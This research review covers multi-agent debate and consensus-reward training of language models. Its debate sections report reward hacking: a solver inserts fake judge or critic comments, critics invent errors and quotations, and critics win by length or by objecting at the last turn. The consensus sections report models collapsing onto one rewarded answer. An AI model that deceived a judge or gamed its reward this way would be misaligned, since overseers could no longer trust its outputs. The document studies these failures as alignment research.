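These are the results on MATH after one round of training. The margin of error on each score is about 4 points.

| Model | Untrained debate | One trained model plays every agent | Separate generators and critics |
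|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 4B | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.6% | 52.4% | 57.4% |

The advantage of separate agents is small enough in each row to be due to chance, but it appears in all four rows. It also grew with more rounds of training. Over five rounds with separate agents, Phi-3 improved from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%, while a single model stopped improving after the first round and then declined.

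Agreement among the separate agents stayed about the same over those rounds, so a group can become more accurate without agreeing more. The single model's diversity fell sharply. Subramaniam and colleagues measured the single model's agreement without a debate and the separate agents' agreement after one. Debate usually increases agreement, so the difference is more impressive.

Conformity could have changed even though agreement stayed steady. For example, the critics could have become more deferential while the generators gave them more varied answers to choose from. The researchers don't report harmful or helpful flips, or any tests with scripted peers.

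MV-SFT, which Samanta and colleagues present as their comparison with this method, did poorly in their experiments. But MV-SFT has no separate critics, so its results are weak evidence of how well the full version works.

### Turning a debate into a single model

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, use debate to train one model that can later work alone. Three agents debate for up to five rounds, and their consensus becomes the label, or the majority answer if they never agree. A student model then trains with GRPO on this reward:

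reward = 2 × (matches the consensus) + 0.5 × (correct format) + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

A 120-token reply gets a brevity reward of 0.18 and a 480-token reply gets almost none, so agreement matters far more than length.

The student sees only the question, not the debate. It gets no practice in deferring to peers or resisting them, so any change in its conformity would be a side effect. Song and colleagues' runs without peers suggest that the student could become more accurate without conforming much more or less, since that training made a Qwen model much more accurate alone but didn't clearly change how willingly it gave up answers.

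On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, the six students gained an average of 8.9 points when answering alone. Most of the reported scores match the best of six training settings, so they are probably a little optimistic. The students did better when they trained on all the questions than on only those the agents had argued about. The larger set may have helped only because of its size, but the result shows that the method also benefits from questions on which the agents agreed immediately.

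Debate improved accuracy less after training. Before training, debate raised Llama 8B's accuracy on GSM-Plus from 55.6% to 60.8%. After training, the model scored 66.2% alone, and the best debate among trained copies scored 66.5%.

### A prompt against sycophancy

Srivastava and colleagues noticed that debaters often dropped right answers and copied confident wrong ones, a behavior the researchers call sycophancy. They therefore changed the debate prompt before collecting any training data. Under their Reflect-Critique-Refine method, each agent must say why its own answer might be wrong, find a flaw in each of two peers' solutions, and change its answer only if it adds a new reasoning step. The published prompts are looser, with instructions to look for errors and then explain why the agent is defending its answer, correcting it or agreeing with a peer.

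On GSM-Plus, the new prompt cut the average sycophancy rate from 0.28 to 0.13 and raised the accuracy of three-agent debates by 3.7 points. However, it is unclear what the rate measures, because the paper defines it in two ways. The main text defines it as the share of agents that switch to a peer's wrong answer without new reasoning, so an agent can lower the rate by inventing a reason for the same switch. An appendix counts any switch to an answer a peer had given, which would include switches to correct answers.

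The researchers also counted answer changes in both directions among untrained models that used the new prompt. On GSM8K, three copies of Mistral 7B made 203 changes from right to wrong and 894 from wrong to right. For three copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the counts were 265 and 317, and for the smallest Qwen they were 414 and 393. Weak models evidently still led each other to wrong answers under the new prompt. Srivastava and colleagues report only accuracy for debates among trained students, so the fall in sycophancy is evidence about the prompt and not about the consensus reward.

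### Forgetting in small models

Repeating the cycle brought little further benefit and sometimes damaged the model. Srivastava and colleagues describe the damage as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. They found it mostly in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced the forgetting and roughly halved a measure of how far the model drifted in a round, from 0.37 to 0.19.

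Their detailed results show that a low temperature and a larger model don't guarantee stability. At a temperature of 0.2, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 75.1% on GSM8K after 5,000 training steps and 3.3% after 10,000. At the same temperature, Llama 8B fell from 84.9% to 0.15%, but it stayed at 85% at 0.8. Scores so close to zero suggest the models had stopped giving readable answers rather than forgotten how to do arithmetic.

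## When does rewarding agreement entrench shared errors?

Rewarding agreement entrenches an error when a model already gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, and when its errors on different questions resemble each other. Models that train on their own majority answers often improve at first, sometimes as much as models that train with an answer key. But over long training on many questions, they can end up agreeing on answers that are nearly all wrong. Most of this evidence comes from models that vote without discussion.

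### How a vote strengthens the leading answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the wrong one 60% of the time. If a program samples five answers independently, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are:

(10 × 0.6³ × 0.4²) + (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The vote is wrong 68% of the time, more often than a single sample. A vote of 65 samples would be wrong about 95% of the time.

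Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. The model's likeliest answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favor some other answer. More samples remove only the bad luck. If a model is right with probability ρ, the chance that a vote of *m* samples misses its likelier answer is at most

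e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

For a model that is right 30% of the time, a majority vote over 65 samples is wrong more than 99% of the time.

The threshold is one half only when there are two possible answers. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time, the right answer will usually win a vote among the model's responses, because no wrong answer is nearly as common.

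Training then acts on the result of the vote. The simplest policy-gradient method works like GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of one answer against the other, and *k* of *n* samples give the majority answer. Averaged over the samples, the update is

increase in the majority answer's log-odds = learning rate × (k/n) × (1 − k/n)

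This is never negative, so a vote moves the model toward the winning answer unless the samples are unanimous, in which case the model doesn't change. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula. Averaged over all possible votes of five, the model in the example moves toward the wrong answer by 0.057 times the learning rate. With an answer key, it would move toward the right one by 0.192 times the learning rate. Each step toward the wrong answer also makes the next vote slightly more likely to be wrong.

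### The collapse proposition

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the result of repeating this process as a proposition. If the reward is 1 for the most common sampled answer and 0 for any other, training raises the probability of the model's likeliest answer until it reaches 1. If that answer is wrong, the model becomes certain of a mistake. The proof makes several assumptions:

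- The winner of the vote is always the model's likeliest answer, so sampling luck never changes the label.
- The model has separate adjustable numbers for each question, so learning on one question has no effect on another.
- The updates are small, and the penalty for moving away from the original model is negligible.

The proof shows that the probability keeps rising, but it includes no argument for the claim that the probability reaches 1. A rising probability could level off at 0.9. In the two-answer example, it can't level off below 1 if the winner stays fixed, because the average push disappears only as the winner's probability approaches 1.

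In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) estimate how quickly rewarding agreement entrenches the majority answer. They find that, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, fully optimizing the reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) in each round. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 60% probability would rise to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. Real training only partly optimizes the reward in each round, so the rise would be slower. Their theorem also assumes that the majority answer never changes.

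### Why majority rewards often work anyway

Despite this bleak result, training on majority answers can produce large gains. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced, a model trains on the test questions themselves without seeing the answers. It writes 64 replies to each question, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the replies. These are accuracies before and after training:

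| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains are large in mathematics and small on GPQA's science questions. On AMC, a smaller model's average score after training was more than 20 points above its majority-vote score before training, so the model did more than learn to repeat its original majority answers.

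Some of the improvement probably has little to do with better reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference. Training on the easiest problems raised its score on them by 45 points and cut its average reply from 2,339 tokens to 624. The model may have learned to stop rambling and give a readable answer. The gain was 17 points on the hardest problems, where that would help less.

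Zuo and colleagues also explain why many rewards can be right even when the label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 3, and eight replies give 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The program takes 2, the most common answer, as correct. It wrongly rewards three replies and wrongly denies a reward to one, but it correctly gives the other four no reward. On AIME 2024, the labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were initially right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right because the model's wrong answers differed so much from one another.

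The 92% figure overstates the quality of the rewards, because when a question's label is wrong, only wrong replies earn a reward. If the question has only two possible answers, a wrong label reverses every reward for that question.

A better explanation is that training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, which the collapse proposition leaves out. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) examined the updates that majority labels and true labels would produce from the same replies. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of 256 questions. They estimate that the batch's combined update still moved the model toward the right answer on 82% of those 76. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

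In these batches, the errors pointed in unrelated directions and largely canceled out, while the correct labels reinforced each other. Flipping each reward at random with probability ε preserves the average update's direction but shrinks it to 1 − 2ε of its original size, or 40% when ε is 0.3. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that randomly flipping up to 30% of rewards left the direction intact. When they instead flipped the same share by a single rule, choosing the longest correct replies and the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost that direction.

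By this account, a common pattern in the errors matters more than a high error rate. The researchers expect majority labels to fail on widespread misconceptions and on questions that the model revisits until the errors add up. Even in their experiments, training with true labels produced better results on new questions by the end than training with majority labels.

### When long training collapses

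In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers for much longer. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model at first did about as well as when it was trained on the correct answers. On DAPO-17k, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

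*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports two replies from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. In one, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams to prepare a sugar solution. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. It gave 0 as its final answer to both problems and earned the full reward, because all its other replies also gave 0.

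The majority answer to most questions must have changed during training, because zero was surely not the most common answer to most of them at the start. The theorem of He and colleagues rules out such a change. Giving the same answer every time earns the full reward on every question and is easier to learn than science, and it is an extreme example of errors with a common pattern.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent collapse by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with majority rewards and varying the temperature, batch size, number of replies and penalty for drifting from the original model. Even with the most stable combination, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps while the reward kept rising. The starting model made a large difference. Under the default settings, almost none of the rewards were right by step 40 for Llama 3.1 8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.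 A version of Qwen that had already been trained on worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards right throughout.

The number of questions also mattered. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 questions was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason that fits the formula above. On a small set, the model soon becomes unanimous on every question, and unanimous votes produce no further updates. On a large set, the model still disagrees with itself on some questions, so training continues to reward a shortcut that produces agreement everywhere. This may explain why TTRL, which trains on small test sets, looks safer than longer runs.

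Rewarding agreement can entrench a model's errors on its training problems even when there are few of them. He et al. chose 32 problems on which Qwen's initial majority answers were almost all wrong. After 100 training steps, all the majority answers were wrong and agreement was still growing, but accuracy on two other mathematics tests had improved.

### What discussion adds

Discussion changes agents' votes before the majority answer becomes the training label. Suppose five agents are each wrong 60% of the time on a two-answer question, and the minority always adopts the majority's answer. The label is wrong 68% of the time, the same as before the discussion, but the share of questions with unanimous agreement rises from 9% to 100%. A developer who trains only on questions with strong agreement would therefore keep every wrong label, whereas the same filter applied before the discussion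 would have removed most of them.

If the agents check each other's reasons instead, they can reverse a wrong majority. If they keep 90% of their right answers and correct half of their wrong ones, their accuracy rises from 40% to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%. The majority is then wrong 22% of the time if their errors are independent, and 34% of the time if they all make the same errors. Either way, training on the label would now favor the right answer. Agents that keep 90% of their right answers need to correct more than 23% of their wrong ones to raise their accuracy above 50%.

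Debate among untrained models doesn't reliably improve the majority answer. Compared with having each agent reconsider alone, debate in Hao and colleagues' study changed as many majorities from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Labels from such a debate would be no more accurate overall, but Samanta and colleagues got better results from labels taken after debate in Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment.

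The arithmetic and the runs without discussion suggest when training on a discussing group should correct errors and when it should entrench them. These are predictions:

| Condition | Favors correction | Favors entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting answers | The right answer leads, or an agent has it and can show why | A wrong answer leads and no agent can refute it |
| Errors | Scattered and independent | Shared, as with a common misconception |
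| Labels | Stored before training, when most are right | Refreshed from agents that are learning to agree |
| Agents | Models that make different mistakes | Copies of one model |

### Which remedies have worked?

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues kept the true answers for 1% of DAPO-17k, about 170 problems, and used them to find the step at which accuracy peaked. Accuracy on their other tests peaked at nearly the same step. Early stopping preserves the gains, but it doesn't correct errors the model has already learned.

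Taking majority answers from the original model once and keeping them fixed made training much more stable, with about the same accuracy as refreshed labels had reached. With fixed labels, a model that answers 0 to everything earns a reward only where the stored label is 0. However, the original model's mistakes stay in the labels even if the model later improves.

Another experiment trained the model on only the easiest third of the problems. Choosing them by how often the original replies agreed, which requires no answer key, worked about as well as choosing them by accuracy. The model kept improving over three passes through the data and did about as well as one trained with true answers on the full set. Selecting by agreement would backfire on misconceptions, where a model is consistently wrong.

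#### Keeping minority answers

Several methods reduce the influence of narrow votes. These votes are especially risky in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Each reply in the largest group gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), where *s* is the group's share of all replies. With 16 replies, that advantage is 2.6 if only 2 agree and 0.38 if 14 agree. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. *RESTRAIN* (2025) keeps minority answers as weighted possible labels and penalizes all the replies when agreement is very low.

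Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when a vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. But they designed it to limit the damage from sampling luck, and they acknowledge that without outside information no method can generally recognize when a confident majority is wrong.

Other methods look for answers that still get votes when the question is reworded or the model is altered. *Self-Harmony* (2025) words each question in two ways and scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its two vote shares, which is low if either share is low. Suppose a wrong answer gets 60% under one wording and 10% under the other, while the right answer gets 30% under both. Adding the shares favors the wrong answer, 70 to 60, but the harmonic mean favors the right one, 30% to 17%. *Dual Consensus* (2026) gets its second set of votes by temporarily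 making the model unlearn its dominant answers. Neither method helps if the same wrong answer gets the most votes both times.

Zhang and colleagues reward the reasoning instead, by measuring how early and steadily the steps of a solution point to its final answer. Their rewards stayed more accurate during training than majority votes did, but the final scores hardly differed. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% with their method and 78.2% with TTRL.

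#### Checking some of the answers

A check that doesn't depend on the model's own votes can overrule a wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to verify solutions, so a popular but false answer can lose. In the two-answer example, using the true answer on 23% of such questions would turn the average push toward the right answer, if learning carried over fully between questions.

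He and colleagues trained two small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each model's checks of its own solutions as rewards. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, but then recovered, and its real performance kept rising. Rewarding self-checked solutions worked better than rewarding the model's confidence. They didn't compare this method with majority voting on the same puzzles, and many questions have no easy check.

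#### Using different base models

Combining votes from different developers' models might correct an error that one model makes repeatedly, but there is little evidence that this works as a training remedy. One method that He and colleagues list, RLCCF, takes votes from several models and gives more weight to models whose own samples agree. That weighting can let a model that is consistently wrong outvote the others. Suppose three models each give ten answers, and each vote is weighted by how many of that model's answers match. One model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, which scores 10 × 10 = 100. The other two each give the right answer seven times, which scores 2 × 7 × 7 = 98. The wrong answer wins, although the right one would have won an unweighted vote by 14 to 10. Different models also share many errors, as the strong correlations between GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama showed,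 so adding models may bring in less new information than their number suggests.

### Collapse without deference

A model that answers 0 to everything agrees perfectly with its copies, but it isn't conforming to them, because it would give the same answer alone. In the runs that collapsed, the model never saw peers' answers, so these runs provide no measurements of resistance, utility or harmful flips, and they don't link collapse to deference. Samanta and colleagues' results don't link the two either, although their training prompts included peers' solutions.

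Collapse could make a model harder to sway, because peers would have to overcome its greater confidence in each answer. The model would hold both right and wrong answers more firmly, so its resistance would rise while its utility fell. However, Hu and Qu found that small models often abandon answers they had given a probability above 99%, so a collapsed model might still follow its peers.

Researchers could test how consensus training affects conformity by showing the same scripted peer answers to versions of a model saved before training, at peak accuracy and after collapse. If the collapsed version kept its answers whether the peers were right or wrong, the training would have made it stubborn. If it switched to whatever the peers said, the training would have left it certain when alone but deferential in a group.

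## What happens when models are rewarded for persuading a judge?

In the form of debate that Irving and others proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue against each other, and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. A debater that concedes loses its reward, so it is under pressure to write what the judge will accept rather than to agree with its opponent. The judge has to decide how far to trust two debaters that are both rewarded for winning its vote.

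Giving debaters opposed rewards doesn't guarantee that they will disagree. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that when two debaters each proposed their own answer, they often presented essentially the same solution. They then agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued over details that didn't matter. Researchers therefore usually build in disagreement, either by assigning each debater a different answer or by having one model solve a problem and another attack the solution.

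### Defending a side and holding a belief

A debater with an assigned side keeps its answer because the rules require it. Measures used for ordinary discussion would give it 100% resistance and 0% utility, but these figures would not show how it behaves when it is free to choose its answer. A model that holds an answer because it has checked the work should drop it when someone points out a real mistake, whereas a debater defending an assigned side has an incentive to hide the mistake.

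Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied the difference using questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, each question five times and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model held the same view after the rewording. Before a debate, they told the model about a judge who would probably take the opposite view, then let the model choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice.

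The models tended to choose the judge's presumed side over their own. This suggests that when models are free to choose their answers, rewards from a judge could push them toward the judge's existing views. It doesn't show that the models' beliefs changed, because a sensible advocate might make the same choice.

Yet the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The experiment involved no training. It also can't show whether pandering would have worked on a judge who held the views in the description, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not play that character.

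### Learning to win arguments about stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) presented the first evidence that training models to win debates can help a judge find the right answer. An attempt the year before had found no significant gain. In the 2024 study, the debaters argued over questions about short stories they could read, while the judge saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

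Both debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, which had first learned to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters. The researchers then trained it on its own debates with a modified form of DPO:

1. Each time the debater in training had to speak, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side.
2. A program continued the debate from each speech to the end.
3. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, stated its confidence in the debater's side. The average over the continuations became the speech's reward.
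4. The algorithm trained the debater to prefer the speech with the higher reward.

Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. This version also uses the size of the difference:

target preference for speech A = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (reward of A − reward of B)))

If speech A leaves the judge 70% confident and speech B leaves it 50% confident, the target is 80%. Both speeches defend the same answer, so the method teaches a model how to argue but not which answer to hold.

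Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 points, although neither the judge nor the debaters had been trained to improve it. The fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as they had at first, which probably helped because the judge could see only the quoted parts.

### What an opponent adds

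Arnesen and colleagues also trained a single adviser, called a consultant, that argues for one answer with no opponent. That answer is wrong half the time. Training raised the share of verdicts in the consultant's favor from 36% to about 50% but did not make the judge more accurate. The consultant also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

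An adviser without an opponent does most harm when the judge is agreeable. Before the researchers retrained it, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time. If consultants are wrong half the time, a judge that agrees that often can't be right more than 78% of the time, even if it accepts every true claim. Retraining the judge removed most of this bias. The researchers then compared four ways of informing it:

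| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. The judge did almost as well with opposing consultants who never saw each other's speeches as with debaters who could reply to each other. The remaining two-point gap may also reflect the debaters' different training. Judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could answer the other. Refutation therefore seems to have mattered little, and the results give no sign that the debaters learned to weigh an opponent's argument.

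### A solver and a critic in one model

By 2026, researchers had begun to train stronger debaters on problems that the judge could read in full. In the most thorough study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model, rather than an answer key, is used to score responses. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

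Each exchange has four steps:

1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acts as the solver. It reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, acts as the judge. It reads both texts and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the solver's final answer is right.
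4. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight verdicts favor the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Training in either role updates the same weights, while the judge stays frozen. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model overseen by an older one might.

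As a hypothetical example of what these rewards encourage, suppose the judge accepts 95% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones when the critic concedes. When the critic objects, the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones.

| | Solver's reward, right solution | Solver's reward, wrong solution | Critic's reward, right solution | Critic's reward, wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
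| Critic concedes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Critic objects | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The critic earns more by objecting than by conceding, whether the solution is right or wrong, so it should learn never to concede. But its objections widen the gap between the solver's rewards for right and wrong solutions from 0.35 to 0.60, which makes it easier for the solver to learn to produce right ones. A critic that never concedes can still help train the solver, provided its objections lower the rewards for wrong solutions more than for right ones.

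### What the critic did for the solver

These are the highest accuracies the solver reached on problems it had not trained on:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer against the right one | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge and training with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because their calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The result pools four runs with a critic and three without.

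The difference after the peak matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the reward kept rising. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that depends on stopping training at the right time is risky.

The researchers followed the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they are unrelated to it:

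MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, respectively, while FP and TN count the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The solver's average reward is 0.74 and the MCC is 0.66. Now suppose the solver learns to write more convincingly without getting better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 21 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.90, but the MCC falls to 0.44.

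The judge's MCC fell steadily during training without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. This may be because the solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's or the critic's own. These appeared in about 90% of its responses by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the solver's steps. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to do this, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

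### The critic stopped conceding

The critic's behavior is the closest thing in this study to a measurement of conformity. Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solver was right, but late in training it rarely did. The standard prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way, pointing out skipped steps or quibbling about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

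The critic therefore yielded less often, but not because it had become better at recognizing when to yield. By then the solver was right about three-quarters of the time, so the critic, which almost always objected, must often have objected to right answers. Kenton and colleagues don't report separately how often it yielded to right and wrong solutions.

Another experiment suggests that the critic could have told right solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers rewarded it only for classifying a fixed solver's solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

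In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In their plan, a developer would use only the solver's first response after training, so the critic may lie as long as the solver learns to be right. However, the two roles share one set of weights, so a habit of never conceding could carry over to other situations in which the model reads someone else's answer. The study doesn't test whether this happens or whether the habit stays tied to the critic's prompt.

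### Telling the debaters to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the rewards could overcome bad instructions by telling the solver to give wrong final answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. As training went on, it ignored the prompt, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the normal prompt. The judge again stayed more reliable with a critic than without one.

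In another run with a weakened judge, the researchers told both the solver and the critic to mislead. The solver still became about as accurate as in ordinary debate, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing it. Solving the problem was probably the solver's easiest way to win, while the critic had no similar incentive to be truthful. The researchers call this a mild test because a model might pursue a goal learned in training more persistently than it follows an instruction in a prompt.

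### How the critic won by length

These results depended on limiting the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Even with limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge find against the solver. The limits kept the game balanced, but they also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to mislead the judge unless developers restrict them.

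A weaker judge was easier to mislead. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to under 50 words, the critic began bluffing and routinely made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver give a rebuttal made this judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In early experiments with the normal judge, the researchers found no benefit from a rebuttal.

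### Better answers from a misled judge

Wells and colleagues used a similar game and got a less reassuring result. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder MATH competition problems, with either Llama 3.1 8B or the untrained Qwen model as the judge. In one version, the critic responded once to the solution. In the other, the solver then wrote a rebuttal and the critic responded again.

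The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training with an answer key. With the Qwen judge, the methods were hard to tell apart.

Meanwhile, the judges increasingly rejected correct answers. With the Llama judge and the longer debate, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps of training. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, usually by calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof. With the Qwen judge, the share also fell, but more slowly and by less.

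The solver could keep improving because its training compared its own attempts with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The solver loses nearly every debate, but a right solution earns 0.08 more on average than a wrong one, so the algorithm still favors right solutions. This gap is much smaller than the 0.60 in the earlier example, and it would disappear if the judge accepted right and wrong solutions equally often.

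In the longer debates, the critic also learned to agree with the solver in its first response and then call the solution incorrect in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. Anyone who measured conformity from the critic's first response would have wrongly counted this tactic as agreement.

### Why one judge held up better than the other

The two studies differ in many ways at once:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
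|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard, with plenty of room to improve | Easier, and largely within the model's ability at the start |
| Judge | About as good as the solver at the start | A much smaller model, or the solver's own starting version |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| What the judge decides | Whether the final answer is right | Whether the proposed solution is valid |
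| Last word in the main debates | Critic | Critic |
| Runs | Several with debate and several without | One for each set-up |

Wells and colleagues blame the fact that the critic had the last word and no incentive to be honest. But both were also true in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so they can't explain the difference on their own. The length limit is a better candidate, since the DeepMind critic also dominated when it could write freely. The judge's task probably matters too, because an incomplete proof is a reason to reject a solution only if the judge is grading the proof.

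Kenton and colleagues emphasize that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to handicap the solver by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues also updated all of their model's weights and used more capable models. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. The two studies' results are more alike than their titles suggest. In both, the solver improved, and the critic misled the judge when it had the opportunity.

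Redesigning the game may not be enough to fix the incentives. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in a prover–estimator game, a newer form of debate designed to stop players from winning with arguments too convoluted to check. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Does the critic have to learn?

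A critic's presence alone might help. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a way to study this question with less compute and without changing any weights. For each problem, the researchers collected 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. They then imitated training by selecting the solutions the judge rated highest and the critiques that lowered its ratings the most.

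On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made accuracy fall as the win rate rose. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made essentially no further difference to accuracy on programming problems, formal proofs or visual puzzles. The main tests covered only 28 questions, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

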